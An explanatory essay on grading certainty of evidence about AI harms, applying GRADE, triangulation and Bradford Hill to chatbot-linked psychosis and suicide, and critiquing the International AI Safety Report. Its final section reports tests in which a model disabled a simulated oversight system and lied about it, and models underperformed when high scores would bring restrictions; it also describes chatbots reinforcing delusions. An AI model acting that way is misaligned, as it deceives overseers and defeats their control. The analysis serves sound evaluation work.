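Interviews and observations can show how a harm happens, but they don't produce an effect size. Reviewers can rate these findings with CERQual, a companion to GRADE. The rating reflects whether a finding is, in the GRADE Working Group's words, "a reasonable representation of the phenomenon of interest".

Suppose a review of interviews finds that welfare officials accept AI recommendations they doubt because overruling the system takes extra paperwork. Reviewers start by rating their confidence in this finding as high, then lower the rating if the studies had serious flaws in their methods, if the interviews only partly fit the finding, if the interviews were few or lacked detail, or if they took place in a very different setting. A high final rating would mean that the explanation is probably right for some officials, but it would not show how many.

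### How climate and cancer experts rate evidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) separates confidence from likelihood. Its authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two ratings into a level of confidence from very low to very high. They use separate terms for the probability of an outcome, where "very likely" means at least 90%, "likely" at least 66% and "unlikely" at most 33%.

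This would suit forecasts about AI, because a brief could give a probability and then say how little evidence supports it. Printing the number is better than using the verbal term, because a 21% chance of an AI catastrophe is "unlikely" in IPCC language, and many readers would find that word reassuring.

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) rates how strong the evidence is that something can cause cancer. Group 1 means that it does, group 2A that it probably does and group 2B that it possibly does. Group 3 is for things the agency cannot classify. The groups do not indicate how many cancers something causes.

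In 2015, IARC put processed meat in group 1, which also contains tobacco, and some newspapers reported that bacon ranked alongside smoking. But the risks are very different in size. IARC reported that eating 50 grams of processed meat a day was associated with an 18% higher risk of bowel cancer, which would raise a 5% risk to 5.9%. Smoking makes lung cancer roughly 15 to 30 times as likely. The World Health Organization (WHO) cited estimates of 34,000 cancer deaths a year from diets high in processed meat and about a million from tobacco.

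In 2019, a panel that used GRADE rated similar evidence on processed meat as low or very low certainty. This only partly contradicts IARC's rating, because IARC judged whether processed meat causes cancer at all, while the panel judged how much people would benefit from eating less of it. The panel also gave less weight to non-randomized studies. A headline that "scientists confirm chatbots can cause delusions" would be like a group 1 rating, in that readers would still need to know how often it happens.

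### From a failed test to harm in use

Suppose a laboratory sends a chatbot 1,000 messages written to resemble those of people at risk of suicide, and 90 of the answers (9%) are dangerous. A brief then cites the test as evidence that the chatbot increases self-harm among its users.

GRADE has no settled starting level for tests of models. The laboratory controls what the chatbot receives, much as in an experiment, so we can start with a generous rating of "high" and then consider each of the five reasons to lower it.

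**Risk of bias.** The people grading the answers may know which company made the chatbot, or the researchers may report only the worst of several runs. Readers often cannot check for these problems. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiled about 102,000 published test results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and metric lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. We will assume that this laboratory reported everything and used graders who did not know which company made the chatbot.

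**Inconsistency.** Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported results for 98.2% of model-test pairs. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of cases. If only one laboratory has run our test, we have no grounds to lower the rating for inconsistency, but we also don't know whether others would get the same result.

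**Imprecision.** The 95% interval for the failure rate is about 7% to 11%, which is precise enough for most purposes if the 1,000 messages really differ.

**Publication bias.** Laboratories may be less likely to publish tests in which nothing went wrong. We have no specific evidence of this here, so we leave the rating unchanged.

**Indirectness** weakens the evidence for the claim. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) assesses it by comparing the studies with the claim on four points.

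| | The claim | The test |
|---|---|---|
| People | Distressed people who use the chatbot | None; researchers wrote the messages |
| Product | The current chatbot, with its safety filters | One version, perhaps without the filters |
| Comparison | What these people would do without it | None |
| Outcome | Self-harm | Answers that graders considered dangerous |

The mismatch in outcomes is the most serious. A dangerous answer is a surrogate outcome, one that researchers measure in place of the outcome people care about. For example, new treatments for patients with kidney failure can improve blood levels of calcium and phosphate without necessarily preventing fractures or heart attacks. Guyatt and colleagues would lower the rating by two levels for blood measurements like these, but perhaps by only one for bone density, which is a better guide to fractures. A test in which no person reads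 the chatbot's answers is more like the blood measurements, while an experiment that measured whether the chatbot's advice changed volunteers' decisions would be more like bone density.

The test result is compatible with very different amounts of harm. As a rough calculation, suppose that in a million real conversations about suicide, 0.5% of answers are dangerous and one in 1,000 of those leads to self-harm that would not otherwise have happened. That is five cases. If 9% of answers are dangerous and one in 20 of those leads to such harm, there are 4,500 cases. The test measures how often the chatbot fails on difficult messages, but not how people respond to its answers. It could also understate the danger if real conversations are much longer than the test messages and the chatbot becomes less careful as they go on.

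We would therefore lower the rating by two levels, from high to low. If we treated the test like other evidence without a comparison group, it would start at low and end at very low. We prefer the rating of very low because the claim is about an effect on people and the test involved no people. The test is much better evidence for narrower claims.

| Claim | Our rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
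| The tested version gives dangerous answers to about 9% of messages like these | High or moderate | The test measured this directly, but only one laboratory ran it |
| The current version does the same | Moderate or low | The company may have changed how it responds |
| About 9% of answers in real conversations about suicide are dangerous | Low | The test messages may be harder than real ones |
| Using the chatbot increases self-harm | Very low | The test did not measure self-harm or compare users with non-users |

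For some harms, the gap between test and use is small. If a model prints a real person's private phone number during a test, the output is already a breach of privacy. Reviewers should therefore not lower the rating of every laboratory result by the same amount. *Effect of Ghrelin on Mortality and Cardiovascular Outcomes*, a review of experiments on rats and mice, lowered its ratings by one level by default. This simple rule would treat the leaked phone number and the unread suicide advice alike.

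Indirectness can lower the certainty of evidence even when a test is accurate. *Methodological challenges in appraising evidence on diagnostic testing for WHO guidelines* describes a hepatitis C test. The evidence on its accuracy was precise and consistent, but the evidence for recommending it was only moderate because it was unclear how the test's slightly lower accuracy would affect patients' health.

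### Evidence about models that have been replaced

Companies often replace a model before anyone has finished studying it. Medicine had a similar problem during the covid-19 pandemic. Randomized trials in 2020 and 2021 found that certain antibody treatments reduced deaths, and the WHO recommended them. Laboratory studies later showed that the antibodies worked much less well against new variants of the virus. Guyatt and colleagues report that the guideline panel had no new trials, but it concluded that the old ones were now very indirect evidence and strongly recommended against the treatments.

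New technology raises the same question. People writing guidelines on glucose monitors for diabetes have had to choose between leaving out studies of obsolete devices and including them with a lower rating. For AI, we would usually include the older studies, because we might have no evidence without them. How far we lower the rating depends on whether a newer model is likely to change the result. For example, the Maryland trial tested a study assistant based on GPT-4o. A newer model would probably give better answers, but that alone might not persuade more than 15% of students to use it.

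It can be hard to tell whether an AI product has changed since it was studied. *GUEST* (Kitchenham, Pizard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes new model versions, which companies announce, from changes to the safety filters, hidden instructions and other software around the model, which can happen daily or even hourly without notice. A study that names only the model may therefore describe a version of the product that no longer exists, even if the name is the same.

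A small retest can be more useful than debating the rating. Suppose the laboratory sends a random 200 of its 1,000 messages to the updated chatbot and gets four dangerous answers. That is 2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 5%, so the old figure of 9% no longer applies to these messages. But the company may have trained the new version on the published messages, so new messages of the same kind would be a better test. If the failure rate stays near 9% across several versions, the older results deserve more trust.

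### GRADE applied to machine learning

*Not Every Input Needs Everything* (Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues, 2026) adapts GRADE for a review of 2,289 studies on AI routing, which means choosing which part of a model, which model or which AI agent handles a request. The review is about performance, not harm, but many tests of AI harms have the same weaknesses as the studies it covers.

The reviewers rated every claim that one type of router does better than another as low or very low certainty. They judged 38% of the studies that made comparisons to be at high risk of bias. Researchers had picked their own baselines, so two methods that both "improved" might have been compared with very different baselines. Three quarters of the empirical studies did not report how much results varied between repeated runs. Of the empirical studies that used pretrained language models, 95% did not address whether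 the models had seen the test questions in training.

One claim shows why the low ratings were sensible. Across 20 types of router, the more often studies reported better quality for a type, the less often they reported savings in computing, with a correlation of −0.54. Among studies from named journals and conferences, the correlation was only −0.13. Mai and colleagues rated the certainty of this claim very low.

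The review's starting level for certainty is unclear. Its methods section starts comparative claims at low, but its table of ratings starts everything at high. The best-supported comparison has at least two serious problems, so it would end at low from a high start and at very low from a low start. The review rates it low, which fits a high start. The GRADE Working Group discourages modified versions of its system, partly to avoid this kind of confusion. Some modification is hard to avoid in a field without patients, but "low" in this review may not mean exactly what it means in a review of a drug.

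### Objections to certainty ratings

**Different people can rate the same evidence differently.** Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013), in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*, measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect. When people rated evidence by overall impression, agreement was 0.31 among students and 0.27 among members of the GRADE Working Group. With GRADE, it rose to 0.66 and 0.72. Several of the researchers had helped develop GRADE, and other results are less encouraging. Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues, in *Applying the GRADE tool in systematic reviews*, tried GRADE on two reviews with 48 and 125 studies, and Hartling's team later reported poor to moderate agreement between experienced reviewers. *Interrater reliability of grading strength of evidence varies with the complexity*, which tested a similar system, found that experienced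 reviewers' conclusions "can differ greatly", especially when they could not use a meta-analysis, as is the case for most evidence on AI harms.

BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* accepts that two people may reasonably disagree about a rating, but defends the system because it makes their reasons visible. That is a fair defence, since a reader who thinks we were too harsh on the suicide test can see which step to change. But seeing the reasons doesn't settle who is right. Cochrane advises two people to rate the evidence independently and then agree on any reductions. Authors should also check whether their recommendation would hold if the rating were one level higher or lower. Kitchenham and colleagues advise using AI tools only to check people's ratings, not to produce them.

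Raters also need to use the same version of GRADE. *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, 2025) introduced a shorter version because 20 years of guidance had become outdated and poorly organized. That same year, the working group launched an official GRADE Book with major changes (Cochrane, 2025).

**Many harms cannot be tested in a trial.** Nobody can randomly assign people to be wrongly arrested, for example. Evidence about such harms starts at low, but a trial is unnecessary when the harm almost never happens without the exposure. In a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, 0.85 per 1,000 went to hospital with a perforated bowel within 30 days. Perforations are so rare otherwise that Guyatt and colleagues, in their article on bias, treat the result as high-certainty evidence even without a comparison group. Similarly, nobody is arrested because of a false face match unless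 someone runs a face search. A complete record of searches and the arrests that followed could therefore give a high-certainty rate, but police do not publish such records.

This does not help with psychosis, which also occurs in people who never use chatbots. Non-randomized evidence on it could rise above low certainty if the effect were large, but a moderate effect could still harm many people. If using a chatbot made psychosis or mania 1.3 times as likely, then 0.3 / 1.3, or 23%, of the cases among users would be due to chatbot use. That would be about 130,000 of the 560,000 people a week in OpenAI's figures. GRADE's threshold for a large effect is meant to rule out other explanations, and a harm can fall below it and still be a public health problem. The objection is therefore partly right, and a brief should show how much harm a low-certainty effect would do if it were real.

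**People hear "low certainty" as "low risk".** A low rating means that the true effect may be substantially different from the estimate, so it could be much larger. The standard wording, "may increase self-harm", obscures this because it sounds like a mild warning. A brief should state the possible size of the harm and the certainty in separate sentences. For the chatbot, it could say, "We do not know whether this product increases self-harm. The only evidence is a laboratory test, which cannot rule out either a serious effect or no effect."

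Another common mistake is to write "no evidence" when there is only indirect evidence. Guyatt and colleagues, in their article on indirectness, consider even very low-certainty evidence better than none. Low certainty is also not always a reason to wait. The panel on covid-19 antibodies made its strong recommendation on laboratory evidence alone.

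## Joining different kinds of evidence about one harm

A laboratory test alone provides little evidence about whether a chatbot harms people, but reviewers usually have other evidence. Doctors publish case reports, families sue, companies search their logs, and researchers run trials and read medical records. All of these bear on whether chatbots cause or worsen mental health crises, such as psychosis, mania or suicidal intent. Reviewers can't average a lawsuit with a randomized trial, so they need another way to combine the evidence.

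A chatbot might start a crisis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, or it might make an existing illness worse.

### What triangulation requires

Triangulation means testing one causal claim with methods whose likely errors differ. If one method tends to exaggerate an effect, another tends to hide it, and both find it, neither bias can explain both results. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, set five minimum conditions:

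1. The reviewer compares at least two approaches whose main sources of bias are unrelated.
2. The approaches address the same causal question.
3. The comparison allows for differences in when, and for how long, people were exposed.
4. The reviewer names the main biases of each approach.
5. The reviewer states the expected direction of each bias where possible. Ideally, some of the biases point in opposite directions.

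Running several statistical analyses on one dataset does not qualify, because they all share any flaws in the data.

One example in the article is blood pressure and heart disease. Drug trials, cohort studies and genetic studies all found that lower blood pressure reduces the risk. The likely biases in the trials and cohorts would exaggerate the benefit, yet the genetic studies, which probably had little bias, found the largest benefit. Lawlor and colleagues attribute this difference to duration. The trials lasted 4.6 years on average and the cohorts 13.2, whereas people carry genetic variants all their lives.

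*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) uses "triangulating" more loosely, to describe combining quasi-experiments on social media data with interviews and theory. Interviews can suggest how a chatbot affects someone, but they do not estimate the size of the effect that the quasi-experiments estimate, so they would not count as a second approach under the stricter definition.

### Bradford Hill's nine prompts

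In 1965, the statistician Austin Bradford Hill listed nine things to consider before concluding that an association is causal. They are useful prompts for a reviewer.

| Consideration | What to ask about chatbots |
|---|---|
| Strength | Are crises much more common among users than among similar non-users? |
| Consistency | Do other researchers find the same, especially with other methods? |
| Specificity | Does use go with particular problems, such as delusions, or with distress of every kind? |
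| Temporality | Did the chatbot use come before the crisis? |
| Gradient | Do heavier users have more crises? |
| Plausibility | Is there a known way for a chatbot to strengthen a delusion? |
| Coherence | Does the claim fit what psychiatrists know about these illnesses? |
| Experiment | Do people improve when they stop, or when the company changes the model? |
| Analogy | Do similar exposures, such as a friend who shares the delusion, have similar effects? |

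Hill said that the items on his list were not "hard and fast rules of evidence" (quoted in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*), but people often use them as a checklist. *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill* points out that this checklist has no method for deciding when an item is met, or for drawing a conclusion from the items that are.

Counting how many of Bradford Hill's nine criteria a claim meets can give the wrong answer. Suppose that chatbots are harmless but people who are becoming ill turn to them for company. Researchers could then find, in many studies, that chatbot use is strongly associated with the illness, precedes the diagnosis and is heaviest among the people who become most ill. A causal explanation would be plausible, fit what psychiatrists know and have analogies. The claim that chatbots cause the illness would meet seven of the nine criteria and still be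 false. Temporality differs from the other criteria because a cause has to come before its effect, so failing it can rule a claim out.

### Case reports and lawsuits

Pierre and colleagues described new psychosis in a woman with no history of it, but other case reports point to existing psychosis getting worse. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) reports on a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to confirm his delusions and contradict medical advice. Shah and Morrin had excerpts of his conversations, which many such reports lack. Drugs had a part in starting the episode.

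*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who already believed that he was receiving coded messages online when doctors diagnosed psychosis and prescribed medication. He began spending most evenings with a chatbot only after that, so the chatbot cannot have started his illness. It may have slowed his recovery, but his illness may also have driven him to use it.

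Lawsuits make stronger claims. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organization that represents plaintiffs, announced three new suits against OpenAI in October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026) reports on a mother's suit over her daughter's death, and Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports on a suit by a man with bipolar disorder. These are allegations by people with a reason to emphasize the chatbot's role, but a court case can bring out complete chat logs, which would be better evidence than a doctor's summary.

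Even a distressing chat log does not show what would have happened without the chatbot. About 49,000 people died by suicide in the United States in 2023. If one in ten had discussed it with a chatbot, there would be about 4,900 such logs from that year, even if no chatbot had changed the outcome. The true share is unknown but unlikely to be tiny. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of people used chatbots for their mental health.

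The number of cases is also easy to overstate. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a "case-based synthesis", lists an expert commentary as Case 21 and a review article as Case 22. *The Parallel Consultation*, another review, concludes that this kind of evidence can suggest hypotheses about how chatbots reinforce delusions but cannot establish that they do.

### Why a million users in crisis does not show causation

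OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. With 800 million weekly users, the estimate for suicidal planning or intent amounts to 1.2 million people a week.

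To judge whether that is a lot, we need to know how many people would be in crisis without the chatbot. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia. At that rate, 2.7 million of ChatGPT's weekly users would have it, nearly five times the 560,000 OpenAI counted for psychosis and mania together. So the company's figure could be that high even if the chatbot had no effect.

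It does not rule one out either, because the two figures measure different things. Most people with schizophrenia are not in an acute crisis in a given week, and many would never mention their symptoms to ChatGPT.

The same problem arises for suicide. In recent US government surveys, about 5% of adults said that they had seriously considered suicide in the past year, and about 1.4% had made a plan. If only the second group showed explicit signs to ChatGPT, each person would have to do so in five or six weeks of the year to produce a weekly rate of 0.15%:

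52 × 0.15 / 1.4 ≈ 5.6

If the whole 5% did, one or two weeks each would be enough. OpenAI's category probably falls somewhere between these groups. The background rate might therefore explain all 1.2 million people or leave several hundred thousand unexplained. ChatGPT's users also differ from US adults in age and nationality, so a more exact comparison would not mean much.

Errors in detection add to the uncertainty. Most of the flagged users could be well, as with a test for a rare disease. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged only one user in 2,500 (0.04%), those errors would make up more than half of the 0.07% flagged.

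An excess over the number expected without chatbots would support causation. If 500,000 of the 560,000 would have been ill anyway, the other 60,000 would still be a very serious harm, but the usage data would look the same if there were no excess.

### Trials with volunteers

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week trial for MIT and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Everyone used the chatbot, so the trial could not compare use with non-use. Loneliness fell slightly overall, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season might explain the change.

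People who spent longer with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for how they started. This finding attracted the most attention, but the researchers did not randomly assign how long people used ChatGPT. Someone whose month was going badly might have both talked to it more and felt lonelier.

The comparison of voice with text is better, but adjusting it for time spent partly undoes the randomization. For the same daily use, people with a voice chatbot were slightly less lonely than people with a text one, with coefficients of −0.03 and −0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4. The voices also made people talk longer, for 5.6 or 6.2 minutes a day instead of 4.4, so the adjustment compares voice users with unusually talkative text users.

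*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned participants to either talk to the companion chatbot Replika or play word games without a chatbot for 21 days. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships among that study's 183 participants. With about 90 people per group, a 95% interval would typically extend 0.29 standard deviations either side of the estimate, so a modest harm or benefit remains possible.

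Neither trial measured crises or was large enough to do so. At OpenAI's rate of 0.07%, we would expect 0.7 people out of 981 to show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. An ethical trial would also withdraw anyone who became seriously ill. These trials provide useful evidence about loneliness, which may contribute to a crisis, but almost none about psychosis.

### Clinical records and a national survey

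Two research groups have searched psychiatric records for mentions of chatbots. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a Danish study of nearly 54,000 patients, in which chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports on a study at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, which found 28 cases of psychosis linked to chatbot use among 215,712 mental health patients, or 0.013%.

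The Danish share is 0.07%, which coincidentally matches OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania. The Danish figure is the share of psychiatric patients whose notes described some kind of harm over nearly three years, while OpenAI's is the share of ordinary users who showed signs of illness in a week. A reviewer could not use either figure to confirm the other.

Neither hospital figure measures the risk to patients who use chatbots. Doctors did not routinely ask about chatbots, so the count probably misses many cases. The denominator also includes patients who never used a chatbot. Publicity raises the count, because a doctor who has read about "AI psychosis" is more likely to ask about chatbot use and to blame the chatbot. The Danish researchers think greater staff awareness explains part of the rise they saw over time.

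The researchers also say their study does not document a direct causal relationship. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) nevertheless lists it as an incident in which chatbot use "directly led to" harm. Anyone who counted both the study and the OECD entry would count the same 38 patients twice and add a causal claim that the researchers did not make.

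In the Vanderbilt study, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, three raters read the notes and sorted 73 patients with psychosis into three groups: the 28 cases, 17 patients who had neutral interactions with AI, and another 28 who had delusions about AI but no record of using a chatbot. The last group shows that AI can appear in a delusion without having contributed to it.

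The raters judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 64% of the 28 cases, and rarely that it had set off new ones. Yet 61% of these patients were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 29% of those who only had delusions about AI. The researchers suggest that people in the early stages are vulnerable because they are looking for explanations. Doctors may also ask more questions during a first episode.

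Of the 28 cases, 24 came after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users. Cases per month were about four and a half times as high after the release. But ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 100 million in November 2023 to 800 million in October 2025, so the risk per user may not have risen.

Clinicians' impressions also conflict. The Vanderbilt team began its search after noticing more patients with AI-related delusions, but John Torous, a psychiatrist at a Boston hospital, told the Harvard Gazette in *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) that he had expected a wave of patients that never came.

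In *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) followed people over time and used survey data to imitate a randomized trial, comparing frequent AI users with otherwise similar people. HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression* reports that frequent users scored 0.18 points lower at follow-up on a depression scale from 0 to 27, with a 95% interval from 0.94 lower to 0.59 higher.

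An earlier survey by the same group, *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, found 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression among daily users. That survey measured use and depression at one time, so it could not show which came first. Perlis and colleagues suspect that differences between users and non-users explain such results.

The newer study is reassuring about the average adult, but its low follow-up rate is a serious weakness. Only 3,109 of the 19,099 participants (16.3%) had follow-up data, and people who became very depressed may have been less likely to answer. The study also cannot rule out severe harm to a few people, because if one frequent user in 1,000 became ten points worse, the average for frequent users would move by only 0.01 points.

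### Tests of model responses

Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) describes a test in which researchers sent three versions of ChatGPT 79 statements typical of psychosis and 79 neutral ones. The clinicians who rated the 474 answers were not meant to know which version had written each one. All three versions often gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate answers to the psychotic statements.

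*Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, the study's preprint, reports large odds ratios: 43 for the free version (95% interval 18 to 113) and 9 for the paid version of GPT-5. These are easy to misread because they compare odds rather than probabilities. If 5% of answers to neutral statements were poor, an odds ratio of 43 would mean that about 70% of answers to psychotic statements were poor, which is 14 times as many. Another analysis of the same answers gives an odds ratio of 26 for the free version, so a reader who saw both numbers might think they came from two separate tests.

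The test took place in August 2025. OpenAI reports that its October update raised the share of desired responses in difficult mental health conversations from 27% to 92%, on the company's own test. The August results are therefore weak evidence about later models. Testing single statements may also miss the main danger, since *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that risk builds up over days or weeks of conversation.

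The test makes it plausible that a chatbot can strengthen a delusion by accepting it as true, but the researchers did not observe anyone reading the answers.

### What the lines of evidence support together

| Evidence | Main bias | Likely direction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case reports and lawsuits | People report cases where the chatbot seems to blame | Towards harm | Worsening is plausible in several cases |
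| OpenAI's usage data | No comparison group, and errors in detection | Unclear | Many users show signs of crisis |
| Trials with volunteers | Short, with few vulnerable people | Towards no effect | Small or no effects on loneliness |
| Clinical records | Publicity affects what doctors ask and conclude | Towards harm | A few dozen cases, mostly of worsening |
| Perlis and colleagues' survey | People who became ill may have dropped out | Towards no effect | No average effect on depression |
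| Tests of models | Artificial messages and short conversations | Unclear | Older models often responded badly |

Bias alone could explain these results, because studies found harm when their methods lean towards finding it, and little or no harm when their methods lean towards finding nothing. The lines of evidence also address different questions, because loneliness, depression and psychosis are separate outcomes. The evidence therefore does not yet meet Lawlor and colleagues' conditions for successful triangulation.

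Results that go against a method's expected bias deserve more weight. The Vanderbilt raters were looking for harm from chatbots and still concluded that chatbots had rarely set off new symptoms. That makes their conclusion more credible than the same conclusion from a chatbot company. However, it is hard to tell from medical notes when a psychosis began.

We think chatbots probably worsen delusions in some people who are already ill or becoming ill. The cases, records and tests all fit this claim, which is only about what can happen. The claim that chatbots often cause psychosis in healthy people has much less support. A large average effect on adults' depression is unlikely. The evidence on suicide is mostly lawsuits and usage data, which cannot separate the chatbot's effect from the distress that led people to use it. How often any of these harms occurs is unknown.

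### When two lines share a bias

Publicity about "AI psychosis" biases both case reports and clinical records. An invented example shows how much this shared bias matters. A reviewer starts by giving a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, to the claim that chatbots worsen psychosis in some vulnerable people.

There are three lines of evidence: case reports, clinical records and tests of models. Each has a 90% chance of appearing to support the claim if it is true and a 30% chance if it is false, so each has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the three are independent, the odds become

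(1 / 9) × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3

which is a probability of 75%.

Now suppose that there is a 20% chance that publicity has made both the case reports and the records look supportive, whatever the truth. Otherwise, each looks supportive with probability 0.875 if the claim is true and 0.125 if it is false. Each line by itself still has the same 90% and 30% as before (for instance, 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.9). But the chance that both look supportive is

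if true: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.875² = 0.8125

if false: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125² = 0.2125

Together, the two lines of evidence have a likelihood ratio of 0.8125 / 0.2125 = 3.8 instead of 9, which removes most of what the second line seemed to add.

| Case reports and clinical records | Likelihood ratio of all three lines | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Are independent | 27 | 75% |
| Share a 20% chance of bias from publicity | 11.5 | 56% |
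| Describe the same patients | 9 | 50% |
| Are known to be free of that bias | 147 | 94% |

The last row is the most useful for planning research. If the reviewer could show that publicity had no influence, perhaps because the doctors wrote their notes before any press coverage, each of the two lines would have a likelihood ratio of 0.875 / 0.125 = 7. Removing the shared bias would raise the 56% far more than adding a fourth line with a ratio of 3, which would raise it only to 79%.

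These probabilities are invented, but if a real conclusion holds only when the lines are independent, the brief should say so.

### Can a reviewer tell any story?

Triangulation leaves a lot to judgment, because reviewers can name a real bias for every result they dislike and still end up with a consistent account. For example, a reviewer who believes that chatbots cause psychosis can dismiss the survey on depression because most participants dropped out, and the trials because they were short, while a reviewer who believes the opposite can dismiss the case reports as publicity and the tests as artificial.

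This objection partly applies to the blood pressure example. Lawlor and colleagues assigned directions to the biases after the results were public, and the effect sizes were in the opposite order from the one those biases would produce. Duration of exposure is a convincing explanation, because the effect grows with it across all three methods, but it would be more convincing if someone had predicted it.

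To answer this objection, reviewers must name the biases and their directions before they see the results. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* describes triangulation as mainly prospective, with researchers choosing complementary approaches and then interpreting the results together. Publishing a plan makes it harder for reviewers to dismiss only the studies with conflicting results as fatally flawed. Reviewers still have to use judgment, and they can predict the wrong direction for a bias or choose convenient studies. Our own table is open to the same objection because we knew the results when we wrote it.

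A fairer test would use data that nobody has analysed yet. One option is a negative control, an exposure that should have no effect on psychosis. If heavy use of a navigation app predicted psychosis as strongly as heavy use of a chatbot, the cause would probably be something about heavy phone users. Another option is to compare patients who used ChatGPT with patients who used other chatbots, before and after the October 2025 update. Publicity about "AI psychosis" should affect both groups. If the update's better answers prevent harm, cases should fall among ChatGPT users relative to the others, and the reviewer can record that prediction in advance. The study would need records from many hospitals, because Vanderbilt found only 28 cases in more than three years.

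## How AI safety assessments weigh evidence now

International assessments of AI combine evidence on many risks, and officials may read only the summary. The International AI Safety Report and the work of a new UN panel both describe gaps in the evidence, but neither rates the certainty of its main findings, so readers have to work out for themselves how much evidence supports each one.

### The International AI Safety Report

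Governments commissioned the Report after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and a team of over 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. More than 30 countries and international organizations nominated advisers, who gave technical feedback. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the reviewers, but the writers had full discretion over the content.

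Bengio and colleagues say that over 100 experts contributed to the Report, but according to its disclaimer, it does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor. A brief should therefore not cite it as "over 100 experts agree".

The Report uses evidence published before December 2025, including experiments, surveys, company documents and incident databases. For the 2025 edition, the writers used their own judgment to pick original, influential work that was open about its methods and limitations. Influence is a risky criterion, since the four supportive papers in Greenberg's citation network were also very influential.

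Each risk section lists evidence gaps, which many policy reports leave out. The writers express uncertainty in ordinary words such as "likely" and "plausible", as in the claim that AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks". The IPCC defines such words numerically, but these writers don't, so readers have to guess what probability each word means.

### A summary of field data

The Report's section on AI-generated content and crime relies mostly on evidence from real use. It cites documented scams, rising counts in the OECD's incident monitor, and a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries. In the survey, 2.2% of respondents, or about 350 people, said that someone had made non-consensual intimate images of them. The introduction's phrase "robust empirical evidence" for harms from AI-generated media applies only to the claim that these harms occur, since the Report describes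 the data on how common and severe they are as limited.

Some sentences go further than the evidence behind them. The last row of this table comes from the section on jobs.

| Sentence in the Report | Evidence behind it | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| "Studies show" that 96% of deepfake videos online are pornographic | One study's estimate | One estimate of 96% |
| Since January 2025, AI content has become harder to distinguish from real content | People took GPT-4o's text for a human's 77% of the time | Telling them apart was hard, but GPT-4o dates from May 2024 and there is no earlier figure to compare |
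| AI-generated sexual content has become more prevalent | More realistic images and more reported incidents | More incidents came to notice |
| Early evidence shows no effect on overall employment | Two national studies found no discernible relationship | Any overall effect was too small for these studies to detect |

The 96% figure may also be old. The company Deeptrace published the same percentage in 2019, based on about 15,000 videos. If the figure comes from there, it predates all the image generators whose progress the Report illustrates.

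A reader who checks the main text can catch most of these small errors, but a brief that copies only the summary would present one estimate as several studies.

### A summary of laboratory tests

In the Report, "loss of control" means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Bengio and colleagues argue that for this to happen, AI systems would need sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that lets them do so.

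The evidence on capabilities comes mainly from laboratory tests. In one test, researchers told a model to achieve a goal "at all costs". It disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about what it had done. In other tests, models could not reliably complete the steps needed to copy themselves to new computers, such as passing identity checks. The writers do not estimate how likely loss of control is. They report that experts disagree and that there is too little evidence to tell whether today's behaviour would develop into something more dangerous.

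The summary states that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks". Its treatment of test results that show bad behaviour is careful, but it may give reassuring results too much weight. The same section reports that models increasingly recognize when researchers are testing them, and that some scored lower than usual when told that high scores would lead to restrictions.

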